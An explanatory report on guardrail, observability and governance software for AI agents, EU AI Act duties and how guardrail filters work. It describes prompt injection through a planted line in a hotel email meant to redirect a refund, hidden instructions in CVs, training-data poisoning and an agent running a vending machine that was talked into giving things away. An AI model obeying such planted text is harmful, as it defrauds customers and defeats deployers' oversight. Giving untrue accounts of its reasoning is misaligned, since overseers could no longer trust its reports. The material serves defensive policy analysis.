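# Third-party AI guardrails, monitoring and governance software: do they absorb the demand for controllable AI?

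## What is the question, and what are the tools it concerns?

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can hold a conversation, write software and operate other programs. The best known are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Far more organisations are deployers, which use these models in their own work or products. They include banks, hospitals, shops and travel agencies. A deployer typically pays a frontier developer for access over the internet and never holds a copy of the model.

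Deployers worry about what a model might do in their name, and they can buy external software to supervise it without changing the model itself. Guardrails check a model's inputs, outputs and attempted actions, and block, alter or escalate whatever breaks a policy. Observability platforms record each step an AI application takes so that people can inspect it. AI governance platforms list an organisation's AI systems, match them to legal duties and store evidence of compliance.

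The effect of external tools on developers' incentives is less obvious. Some people who work on AI policy hope that legal duties and the fear of lawsuits will lead customers to demand models that reliably stay within limits, and that frontier developers will then train for this sooner than they otherwise would. External tools give customers another way to meet the same duties. If customers use them instead, developers may never face that demand.

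### One request at a travel agency

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies that add a chatbot for customer relations. A customer asks about cancellation terms, the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, and the agency's reputation suffers. Suppose one agency rents a model to run an agent, meaning a model with access to tools, so that it can also look up bookings, read correspondence and issue refunds.

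A customer writes that she has to cancel a trip to Lisbon. She wants a refund and asks whether the hotel can legally keep her deposit. Before the message reaches the model, a guardrail scans it for attempts to manipulate the agent and finds none. The message then goes to the frontier developer's computers with the agency's standing instructions to be polite, give no legal advice, and send refunds only to the card used to pay. The model requests a lookup of the booking, and the agency's software returns the record. The model then requests the hotel's latest email about cancellations.

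Somebody has planted a line in that email telling any AI system that reads it to send the refund to a different account. This is prompt injection, which is text in material a model reads that tries to make it follow someone else's instructions. The model may treat the line as part of the email's content and ignore it, because the developer trained it to. If the model instead proposes the fraudulent payment, a guardrail that checks actions may detect that the account does not match the booking and hold the payment for a member of staff. A final check on the draft reply removes a confidently worded paragraph about Portuguese consumer law.

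All three of these checks are guardrails as *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) defines the term: external monitors that watch either inputs and outputs or a whole sequence of actions, and that do not modify the model they protect.

Meanwhile, the observability platform has stored a trace, a linked record of every step the agent took to handle this request. The next morning, an employee can open the trace and see that the email came in just before the model proposed the wrong account. The platform may raise an alarm, but recording the payment does not stop it. The trace contributes to auditability, the extent to which an outsider can reconstruct and check what an AI system did and why. It is much better evidence of what the system did than of why, because it does not record the computation inside the model that led to the proposed payment.

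The AI governance platform is the furthest from the customer and may never handle her message. It records who at the agency is responsible for the refund agent, which model the agent runs on, which legal duties apply, who approved it and based on which tests. When an insurer or a large corporate client asks how the agency supervises its AI, someone at the agency exports the answer from this platform.

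### What the developer can change and the agency cannot

Developers first pre-train a model on enormous amounts of text and other data. An algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts such data well. The model then has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it to follow instructions, to refuse some of them, and to rank them when they conflict. They use examples of good responses and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

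OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes a scheme in which every instruction has a level of authority. Neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override a small set of hard rules. A larger set of defaults ranks below these rules, and customers can change them. For example, a user can ask for mockery despite a default against abuse, but a hard rule forbids the model from helping with a bomb.

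The travel agency can therefore rewrite its instructions, withhold the refund tool or rent a model from another developer. But it cannot, from outside, make this model better at recognising that a line in a hotel's email has no authority. That ability is part of model-level controllability, which is how reliably the model itself follows legitimate instructions and limits as a result of its training.

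The line between the two parties is less clear in practice, because some developers let customers train a rented model further. The agencies in Tsoy's example can either train a safer version themselves on their private data or pay the provider to do more safety training. The "safety investment" in that analysis is therefore extra training that changes the model, so the results do not carry over directly to an agency that buys a filter and leaves the model unchanged.

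### The hope: protective technologies first

The idea behind the hope is older than the current industry. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that bans on dangerous technologies have limited power, because somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, and a single breach of a ban on the worst technologies could be fatal. Governments and funders have more influence over the speed and order in which technologies arrive. He called the resulting policy differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For instance, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons spread.

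Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned this into a policy tool in *Differential technology development* (2022), and later renamed it "risk-sensitive innovation". They wrote that using it requires that someone can foresee what a technology will do and that someone can shift its timing, and they found that both are sometimes possible.

Demand is one way to change when AI abilities arrive. Forethought's research note *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (2026) recommends, among other things, that governments promise in advance to buy AI systems with specified helpful abilities, so that companies have a reason to build them early. Liability could have a similar effect without a central buyer. If thousands of travel agencies had to pay for misdirected refunds, they would have a reason to buy models that resist planted instructions. The Institute for Progress,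 a Washington think tank, doubts that the market will do this unaided. Its *Preparing for Launch* (2025) argues that the order in which AI abilities arrive can be changed, but that developers' private incentives to prevent misuse may be tiny compared with the risks the public bears.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives a useful account of when markets supply safety. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year. The Comet never recovered, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen calls this a safety loop, in which the customer suffers an immediate and obvious harm and sellers respond. The loop works badly when harm is slow, diffuse or hard to measure, or when it falls on third parties. It should work well for a stolen refund, because the agency sees the loss within days. Legal duties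 can extend the loop to some harms that the agency would otherwise not feel, such as a leak of customers' data.

The most optimistic version came from Leopold Aschenbrenner in *Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment* (2023). Aschenbrenner expected public alarm, media scrutiny and government pressure to become so intense that whether a developer could release a very capable model might depend mainly on showing that it was under control. Safety research would then be worth a great deal of money. Commenters replied that the market pays to solve the safety problems a company must fix to sell its product, and that solving only those could leave systems that merely appear safe. External tools strengthen this objection. Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that companies will respond to the pressure by making the model itself controllable, but a deployer may find it cheaper to add external tools.

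External tools are also protective technologies, so their growth does not in itself work against differential development. But adding protection around the model could delay building it into the model. A guardrail covers only the deployers who install it and the actions they thought to check, while a trained disposition is present wherever the model is used, including by customers who bought no external tools. Better control is not purely protective, however, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a more useful product. Nielsen counts himself among those who have argued that some safety work plausibly sped up the arrival of dangerous systems. On Bostrom's definition, then, more controllable models are a gain only if control arrives early relative to what the models can do.

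### The absorption claim

Compliance demand is the spending and effort that legal duties or the fear of liability cause. The absorption claim holds that external tools satisfy this demand and so leave frontier developers' training priorities unchanged. It joins two claims that need separate evidence:

- **The spending claim:** the money and effort go to external tools.
- **The training claim:** frontier developers therefore do less to make their models controllable than they would if the tools did not exist.

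The spending claim is somewhat plausible even before looking at budgets. The agency can install a filter this month, but it cannot order a new round of post-training. Auditors also want records, which better training does not produce. It also matters who bears the legal risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economic analysis of accident law, in which who bears the loss determines who invests in prevention, and a party with no exposure tends to invest too little. According to the paper, no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability among the many parties behind an AI agent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports, but does not itself argue for, a growing agreement among scholars that developers can avoid harm more cheaply than users or operators can, subject to various caveats. If those scholars are right and the agency still bears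 the loss, the duty to prevent the theft has fallen on the party less able to prevent it, and the agency will buy whatever tools are on the market.

Some of the money may buy no safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that firms wanting to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and points to evidence of this in cyber insurance. If the agency had not bought external tools, it might have spent the money on legal advice or kept it, so developers did not necessarily lose that money.

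So the spending claim can be true while the training claim is false. A frontier developer may train its models hard against prompt injection because its own products read email and browse the web, regardless of what the travel agency buys. The reverse can also happen, if a developer does less of this training because it expects customers to add filters, but few of them do.

### Two rival possibilities

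External tools might pass the demand for controllable AI on to model developers. When the agency's guardrail holds forty suspicious payments in a month, the traces show which model proposed them, and the agency can complain to the developer or switch to a competitor. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes four other channels through which worry about AI risk can become financial pressure: insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence. All four need reliable information about AI systems, which is roughly what observability and governance software produces. The paper does not claim that market forces are enough to protect the public. The pressure also doesn't reach the developer if an insurer gives the agency a discount for having a guardrail without asking which model the agency uses.

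The other possibility is that external tools make better models more valuable. Two safeguards are substitutes if having one lowers the value of the other, and complements if having one raises it. Invented figures for the travel agency show how either could happen. If 1,000 emails a year contain planted instructions, the model follows 5 per cent of them, and each theft costs €400, the agency loses €20,000 a year. Better post-training that cut the rate to 1 per cent would save it €16,000. If the agency first adds a guardrail that catches four in five fraudulent payments, the loss falls to €4,000 and the same improvement in training saves only €3,200, which removes most of the agency's reason to pay for a better model.

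The answer reverses if the agency would never let an agent issue refunds without a guardrail. The agent would then send no money unless a guardrail was in place, so better resistance to planted instructions in refund emails would be worth nothing to the agency without a guardrail and €3,200 with one. The answer therefore depends largely on whether external tools mostly reduce losses in uses that would go ahead anyway or mostly allow uses that deployers would otherwise forbid.

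*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) gives a technical reason to want both safeguards. However well developers train a robot's model, the robot will sometimes face a situation that the training did not cover, and training alone cannot block a bad decision before the arm moves. The same argument applies to refunds. But it does not show that the two safeguards are economic complements, because in the first set of figures the guardrail is well worth having and still lowers the value of better training.

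*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds, using a formal model, that weak rules aimed only at downstream firms can make AI less safe than no rules would.

### What evidence would tell these apart

The possibilities predict different things about what deployers buy and what frontier developers train for.

| If this is true | Deployers would | Frontier developers would |
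|---|---|---|
| External tools absorb the demand | buy tools when duties take effect, and choose models on price and ability | neglect the weaknesses that tools cover, compared with those that tools cannot reach |
| External tools pass the demand on | use traces and test results to choose between models, and write resistance to attack into contracts | fix failures that customers report, and advertise the results |
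| External tools make better models more valuable | give agents more powers once tools are in place, and then pay more for reliable models | train harder for control as the use of tools spreads |
| Developers act for reasons of their own | buy tools or not, with little effect on training | train for control on a schedule that follows their own products and incidents |

Timing and comparing weaknesses both help to tell the rows apart. A filter can catch a payment to the wrong account, but it can do little about a model that misreports its own reasons. The training claim would look weak if developers made fast progress on both problems, or faster progress on the one that filters handle.

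Even large spending figures cannot settle the training claim, because it is about what developers would have done without the tools, which nobody can observe. Frontier developers also publish little about how they divide their post-training effort. The usable evidence is mostly indirect: published tests of models over time, developers' accounts of why they trained for a property, their terms of sale, and the record of other industries in which customers could buy compliance as an add-on.

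## What do laws and contracts require, and of whom?

External tools can absorb compliance demand only where the law gives customers a duty they can meet without changing the model. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out such duties in great detail. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call it the most globally consequential AI regulation, and it also applies to companies outside Europe that sell their models there. American statutes, national rules on compensation and developers' terms of sale may divide responsibility differently, so conclusions about the Act do not automatically apply to them.

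### Who counts as what under the AI Act

A travel agency that uses a rented model can hold two roles under the Act. It is a deployer because it uses an AI system under its own authority. It is also the system's provider if it builds the system, or has it built, and puts it into service under its own name, even if only for its own use. These definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the current Act. The legal meaning of "deployer" is therefore narrower than the everyday one, which covers both roles. The company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, with separate duties.

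The Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. It lists eight areas in which certain uses are high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI can also be high-risk when it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment.

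The agency's refund agent is in neither group. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The agency has to tell customers that they are dealing with AI and help its staff understand the technology, but the Act's robustness rules do not apply to the refund agent. The Act therefore creates almost no compliance demand around stolen refunds, even though they are a clear failure of control.

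If the agency also uses the model to rank applicants for jobs at its call centre, that system is high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses includes both filtering applications and evaluating candidates. An exemption covers narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, but it never applies to systems that profile people, and a tool that ranks applicants would almost certainly profile them.

### What applies now and what applies later

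The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for listed uses such as hiring now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The delay limits how much of today's spending on external tools these duties can explain.

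Systems that reach the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. If one unit reached the market before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear from the rule whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one is a significant change. If it is, a company has a reason to keep an older, less controllable model, although adding a guardrail might also count as a significant change.

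Model providers' legal duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching them since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. So in December 2026 the law already binds frontier developers, but the agency has another year before it must keep logs or arrange human oversight for its hiring tool, and anything it buys for those duties now is preparation.

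### What the builder of a high-risk system owes

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are under both proper use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and revise those measures as data from real use comes in. It must first address risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and then give the deployer information and training.

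This order gives no clear priority to changing the model over adding a guardrail. The article refers to the design of the system, and a guardrail built into the hiring tool is part of that design.

Article 9 also covers only risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce. Choosing a model is a design decision, so the agency would have a weak argument if it claimed that it could not reduce the risk from a flaw inside a rented model. If regulators agree that the choice is a design decision, Article 9 gives companies a legal reason to compare models before they build around one.

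The rules on data and documentation are harder for the agency to meet alone. Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, including a search for biases. The technical file must describe any pre-trained systems the provider used and, where relevant, the origin and selection of the training data. A governance platform can store this file and show which parts are missing, but it cannot supply facts that only the frontier developer knows.

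Bias also shows a limit of guardrails. If the hiring tool ranks equally qualified women slightly lower than men, each ranking may look reasonable. A filter that checks one application at a time cannot detect this bias, because the pattern appears only across many applicants. The agency can detect the pattern by testing, but then it has to adjust the scores, choose another model or ask the developer for a fix.

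The logging requirement is much easier to meet. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks, notice significant changes and monitor operation. A trace from an observability platform can hold all of these events. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, and technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail for other systems.

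Human oversight is also largely possible from outside the model. Under Article 14, the people who supervise a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Of these, only understanding the system's limits depends much on information from the developer. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take.

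However, approval screens and stop buttons do not guarantee real supervision. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) identifies a clear risk that people will stop exercising independent judgement and approve whatever the AI suggests. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act's approach to oversight fits poorly with systems meant to run largely without people. If a recruiter approves every ranking without reading the applications, the agency has the required controls but little oversight.

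### Does the duty to be robust reach the model?

Article 15 comes closest to requiring model-level controllability. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. They must also withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, such as a line hidden in a CV that tells the model to rank the applicant first. The article mentions inputs designed to make a model err, though it does not name prompt injection.

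The provider may meet much of this duty with measures outside the model. The article allows backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and its listed responses to attacks include detecting and controlling them as well as preventing them. The agency could strip invisible text from CVs, scan them for instructions and send suspicious ones to a person. Whether this is enough depends on what counts as "appropriate", for which the Act sets no numerical threshold.

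The agency cannot fix some weaknesses. The same article covers the poisoning of training data, which means planting examples that teach a model harmful behaviour, and the poisoning of pre-trained components. A company that rents a finished model cannot clean its training data. The company can test for suspicious behaviour and ask what precautions the developer took, but only the developer can prevent the problem or remove it through further training.

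Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that accuracy, consistency and robustness are the right measures for agents, though they think robustness comes closest. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. A first version sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The good results did not carry over to a setting where people pushed the agent in different ways. The newspaper would have learned little about this risk from a declared accuracy score. A spending limit outside the model could have capped the loss, though it would not have made Claude better at running the machine.

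Of the listed systems, only biometric ones can currently involve an outside body's examination before sale. Providers of the rest check their own quality management and technical file. Where harmonised standards exist, a provider that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Because a self-assessment is only as convincing as its records, the procedure creates demand for governance software, but no comparable demand for independent testing of the model.

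### What the user of a high-risk system owes

If the agency buys a finished hiring product from another company, that company is the provider and the agency has only the deployer's duties. It must follow the instructions for use, appoint competent people to oversee the system, make sure any input data it controls is relevant, and monitor the results. If it sees a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also inform its workers before it uses such a system on them.

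None of these duties requires the agency to alter the model, and external tools can help with nearly all of them. Under the Act, the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, is itself to provide a questionnaire template, including an automated tool, for deployers who must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights.

Rejected applicants' right to an explanation is harder to satisfy. If a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them, they can ask the deployer to explain the role AI played and the main elements of the decision. A trace can show that the tool ranked an applicant 80th and that the recruiter read only the top 20, but it can't reliably show why the tool ranked her 80th. Reed and colleagues warn that a language model asked for its reasons will produce a plausible account that need not be true. The agency can probably meet the wording of the duty with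 records, but the applicant may still not learn what counted against her.

Records and filters also affect penalties. Authorities can fine deployers and system providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two. For an agency of that size with €20 million in turnover, the maximum is €600,000. When setting a fine, authorities consider the technical and organisational measures the company had taken, so a well-configured guardrail may reduce the fine, but it is not a full defence. Authorities can also demand further action on a system that complies with every rule but still presents a risk.

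### What suppliers must tell their customers

The agency needs information from the frontier developer, and Article 25 gives it one of two claims to that information, depending on what it bought.

If the agency turns a ready-made general chatbot into a hiring tool, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the company that first sold the chatbot no longer counts as that system's provider. The original company must still cooperate, which under the Omnibus includes providing technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original company has clearly stated that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the agency with no right to that help, and the agency would be breaking those terms by going ahead.

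If the agency builds its own hiring tool on a rented model, a different paragraph applies, which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies a model, tool or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the system provider needs to comply fully. Suppliers have no opt-out like the chatbot seller's, though a developer could presumably still refuse to sell for high-risk uses. The requirement also covers vendors of guardrails and observability platforms when their products become part of the system, except for components offered publicly under open-source licences.

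The Omnibus made breaches of both duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers of tools and components. The Act thus uses contracts to pass on information, but these rules do not determine who bears the loss if that information is wrong.

Disclosure duties cannot reveal every risk. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, give three reasons why the user of an AI system may not know its risks. A supplier may keep them confidential, it may not know that it has created them, or they may arise only when several suppliers' products interact. Article 25 mainly addresses the first. In the third case, the model and the agency's document reader might each work well in separate tests but show a weakness when the reader passes hidden text to the model. The agency is best placed to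 find this problem because only it runs the combination. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise conclude that disclosure duties do not solve the problem of responsibility spread across many parties, and that AI agents widen existing gaps in knowledge.

### What developers of general-purpose models owe

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

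Developers of models that pose systemic risk, meaning danger on the scale of the whole Union, have further duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and intrusion. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which Gardhouse and colleagues say requires extensive measures against misuse.

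These duties may improve controllability indirectly. A developer that has to attack its own model will find cases in which the model ignores its limits, and may correct them through training. But neither article requires the model to follow a customer's legitimate instructions reliably. The duty to mitigate systemic risk also does not specify a method, so a developer could train the model further or put its own filters in front of it.

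The Omnibus contains an example of this neutrality. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider intends this or if the outcome is foreseeable and the system lacks adequate safeguards. In an explanatory passage, the European Parliament and Council list possible safeguards, including refusal training, data cleaning, runtime guardrails and content filters, and express no preference among them. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

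So the lawmakers treat training and filtering as possible substitutes, at least for this harm. A developer that publishes its model's weights has less choice, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. But further training may weaken the trained safeguards too.

The Commission can demand documents from these developers, test a model through its interface or with access to source code, and appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can require mitigation if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, and it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

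Customers also have a small part in enforcement. Companies that build systems on a model can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has infringed the Act, and traces could support the complaint. The agency's complaint would have a clear legal basis if the developer had concealed a known weakness from it, but if the model merely followed a hidden instruction in a CV, the agency would struggle to name the rule that the developer broke.

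### Who answers for an agent's mistakes?

The AI Act is unusual in imposing duties on developers. Reed and colleagues compare it with British regulation of online platforms, data protection and financial services, which targets the organisation using the AI. Under all these regimes, the main way to comply is governance in four stages: identifying risks, putting safeguards in place, monitoring for failure, and improving the safeguards. Sellers of external tools offer a product for each stage.

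Contract law can also bind the user. Reed and colleagues cite a model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law. The model law makes the user of an automated system responsible for the contracts the system concludes, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was not acting as intended. Under such a rule, a travel agency whose AI agent sold a €900 holiday for €90 would have to argue that the buyer should have recognised the mistake.

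More generally, Reed and colleagues note that an organisation's legal responsibility for harm caused by human agents or faulty machines depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions the organisation took. This gives the agency a reason to buy a guardrail even if the model rarely fails, because the guardrail is evidence of a precaution. But the agency's records can also be used against it. Once its traces show repeated attempts at fraudulent payments, it can hardly argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

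Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but also consider each supplier's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This would shift more of the blame to frontier developers for weaknesses that only training can fix.

### Sorting the duties

The table sorts the Act's main duties by what it takes to meet them. "External tools" means the organisation can comply without special help from the model's developer, though it will usually need trained staff as well.

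| Duty | Who owes it | What meeting it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | System provider | External tools, or a simple notice |
| Record events and keep the logs for six months | System provider and deployer | External tools |
| Let people override and stop the system | System provider and deployer | External tools |
| Monitor use, suspend it if necessary, report incidents | Deployer | External tools |
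| Explain the role of AI in a decision | Deployer | External tools |
| Manage quality and keep documents for ten years | System provider | External tools |
| Detect and stop outside attacks during use | System provider | External tools |
| Prevent banned sexual images | System provider | External tools or training |
| Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | System provider | Information from the developer |
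| Document pre-trained parts and training data | System provider | Information from the developer |
| Prevent poisoned training data and remove flaws in the model | System provider | A change to the model or to the developer's practice |
| Give customers information and technical access | Model developer | A change to the developer's practice |
| Document the model, respect copyright, summarise training content | Model developer | A change to the developer's practice |
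| Test for systemic risk, mitigate it, secure the model | Model developer | A change to the developer's practice, possibly to the model |

External tools can address eight of the eleven duties on organisations that build on or use a rented model. Two more depend on information from the developer, and only one clearly requires someone to change the model or how the developer trains it. This count is a rough measure, because one serious flaw in a model can matter more than several record-keeping duties. Still, the Act supports the spending claim, at least for high-risk systems once the rules for them apply.

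Frontier developers cannot meet their own legal duties by relying on tools their customers buy. But most of those duties concern documentation, testing, disclosure and security. The Act does little to directly require that models themselves be controllable, whether or not external tools exist. If the tools weaken legal pressure to train more controllable models, they do so mainly by helping system providers satisfy Articles 9 and 15 with models that would otherwise be inadequate.

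That pressure could grow, because the Act judges high-risk systems against the generally acknowledged state of the art. As guardrails become common, a hiring tool without one will be harder to defend. So will a tool built on a model that hidden text easily misleads, once models that resist this are widely available. How much the pressure grows depends largely on whether the delayed technical standards set a minimum for the model itself or only for the finished system with its filters switched on.

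## How do guardrail filters work, and what do they miss?

If the AI Act's technical standards end up applying to the finished system with its filters on, a deployer's compliance will depend on what those filters can catch. Filters could also reduce spending on better models, but only where they reliably stop the failures that training would have prevented.

### The path of one request

When the customer asks for a refund for her Lisbon trip, guardrails could run checks at five points. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, which documents the chipmaker's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails, lists these as the user's message, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, tool calls and the final reply. Checks on the message and the reply are the most common.

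Her message goes through the input check before the model receives it. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* explains that this check can reject the message, which ends the processing, or alter it, for instance by masking a passport number. The agent then fetches the hotel's email, and a retrieval check can remove the whole email or just the passage with the planted instruction. An agency that installed only an input check would miss the instruction, because the customer did not type it.

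Next, the model proposes a refund by producing text that names a tool, an amount and an account. Only the agency's software can issue the refund, so it can pause for an action check before sending the money, while the refund can still be stopped. Finally, the output check can remove, for example, another guest's phone number from the draft reply.

Each check ends in a decision. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the documentation for another toolkit, lists five options: allow, block, redact, make the model try again or, for tool calls only, wait for a person's approval. The agency loses a customer if a check blocks a valid refund, while blocking a rude reply does almost no harm. Sending the decision to an employee avoids both wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing an action, if the employee has time to review it properly.

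A guardrail also works only where someone has turned it on. In Microsoft's service for building agents, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails overview*. If an administrator sets up a violence filter for the agent's messages and replies but forgets its tool calls, the tool calls are not scanned.

### How a guardrail decides

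The oldest common design is a classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into fixed categories. Microsoft's classifiers cover hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, and the customer chooses how severe the content must be before the service flags it. The "low" setting flags even mild cases, and "high" flags only the worst. Other classifiers check for attacks on the model, personal data and copyrighted text. Fixed categories suit harms that most businesses define similarly. Microsoft's list doesn't include unqualified legal advice, so the travel agency would need another way to filter it.

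It could write its own rule, such as "quote the hotel's terms, but do not tell customers whether they are lawful", and give that rule to a model that judges text against a written policy. OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, with open weights in October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for nuanced subjects, for cases with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed.

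A policy is easier to change than a classifier, but the model may not apply it well. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger model reached 46.3 per cent accuracy on a test that gave it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. GPT-5, a much larger general model, reached 43.2 per cent. These scores are low partly because the test is strict. A model that was right 93 per cent of the time on each of ten independent policies would score about 48 per cent. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better.

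*LPG* (2026) reports that guard models left to reason freely tend to make little use of the policy and rely instead on what they learned in training to treat as unsafe. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that, with images, existing models often recognised risky content but did not reliably change their verdict when the policy changed. A travel agency with unusual rules should therefore test a guard model on those rules, even if the model scores well on general safety.

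Scripted dialogue rules leave less to judgement. NVIDIA's toolkit lets a deployer fix the response to particular requests or set the path of a conversation. The software first reduces a message to a standard form, such as "asks about cancellation", and a rule then determines the next step. The agency could answer every question about deposits with the same approved paragraph. The script fails if the software misclassifies the message, and a deployer who scripts every response has little reason to pay for a language model.

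Hard permission limits check the agent's proposed action, not the conversation. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made one such product generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call that no rule permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which one rule permits refunds below $500 and another forbids any refund more than 90 days after the order. A prohibition always overrides a permission, and identical requests always get identical decisions. The gateway can also hide tools that the agent is never allowed to use.

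More elaborate rules can depend on earlier steps. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that require an approval before a transfer or keep a running total under a budget. A rule can also use a score from a content filter, but then it is only as reliable as that filter.

### Thresholds, false alarms and delay

Many classifiers give each request a score and flag it if the score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad requests (a higher true positive rate) but also flags more good ones (a higher false positive rate). For example, a violence filter may flag a message from a customer who writes that she would kill for a sea view.

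When bad requests are rare, most of a filter's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose a booking site receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are bad, and its filter catches 95 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. The filter catches 950 bad requests, misses 50, and wrongly flags 9,990 good ones. Under 9 per cent of its 10,940 alarms are correct. At two minutes each, an employee would need about 365 hours to check them all.

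A higher threshold might catch 80 per cent of the bad requests and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of the good ones. The site would then have 999 false alarms, and about 44 per cent of its alarms would be right, but it would miss 200 bad requests instead of 50. The better setting depends on how serious the bad requests are, for example whether they are insults or attempts at theft. The customer may not be able to choose the threshold, because many guardrails sold as online services return a verdict without a score, as *Poly-Guard* (2025) notes.

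*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that engineering cannot remove this trade-off between false blocks and misses. For any given information about a request, there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks at each rate of misses, and no combination of filters using the same information can go below it. Better information can help, since a filter that can look up the booking may recognise a fraudulent account number that looks normal in the text alone.

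False alarms are a bigger problem for agents, because one task can involve dozens of checks. If each of *n* harmless steps has an independent probability *p* of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, a formula that *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) applies to whole agent tasks. With a 1 per cent false positive rate and 20 steps, about 18 per cent of harmless tasks are interrupted at least once.

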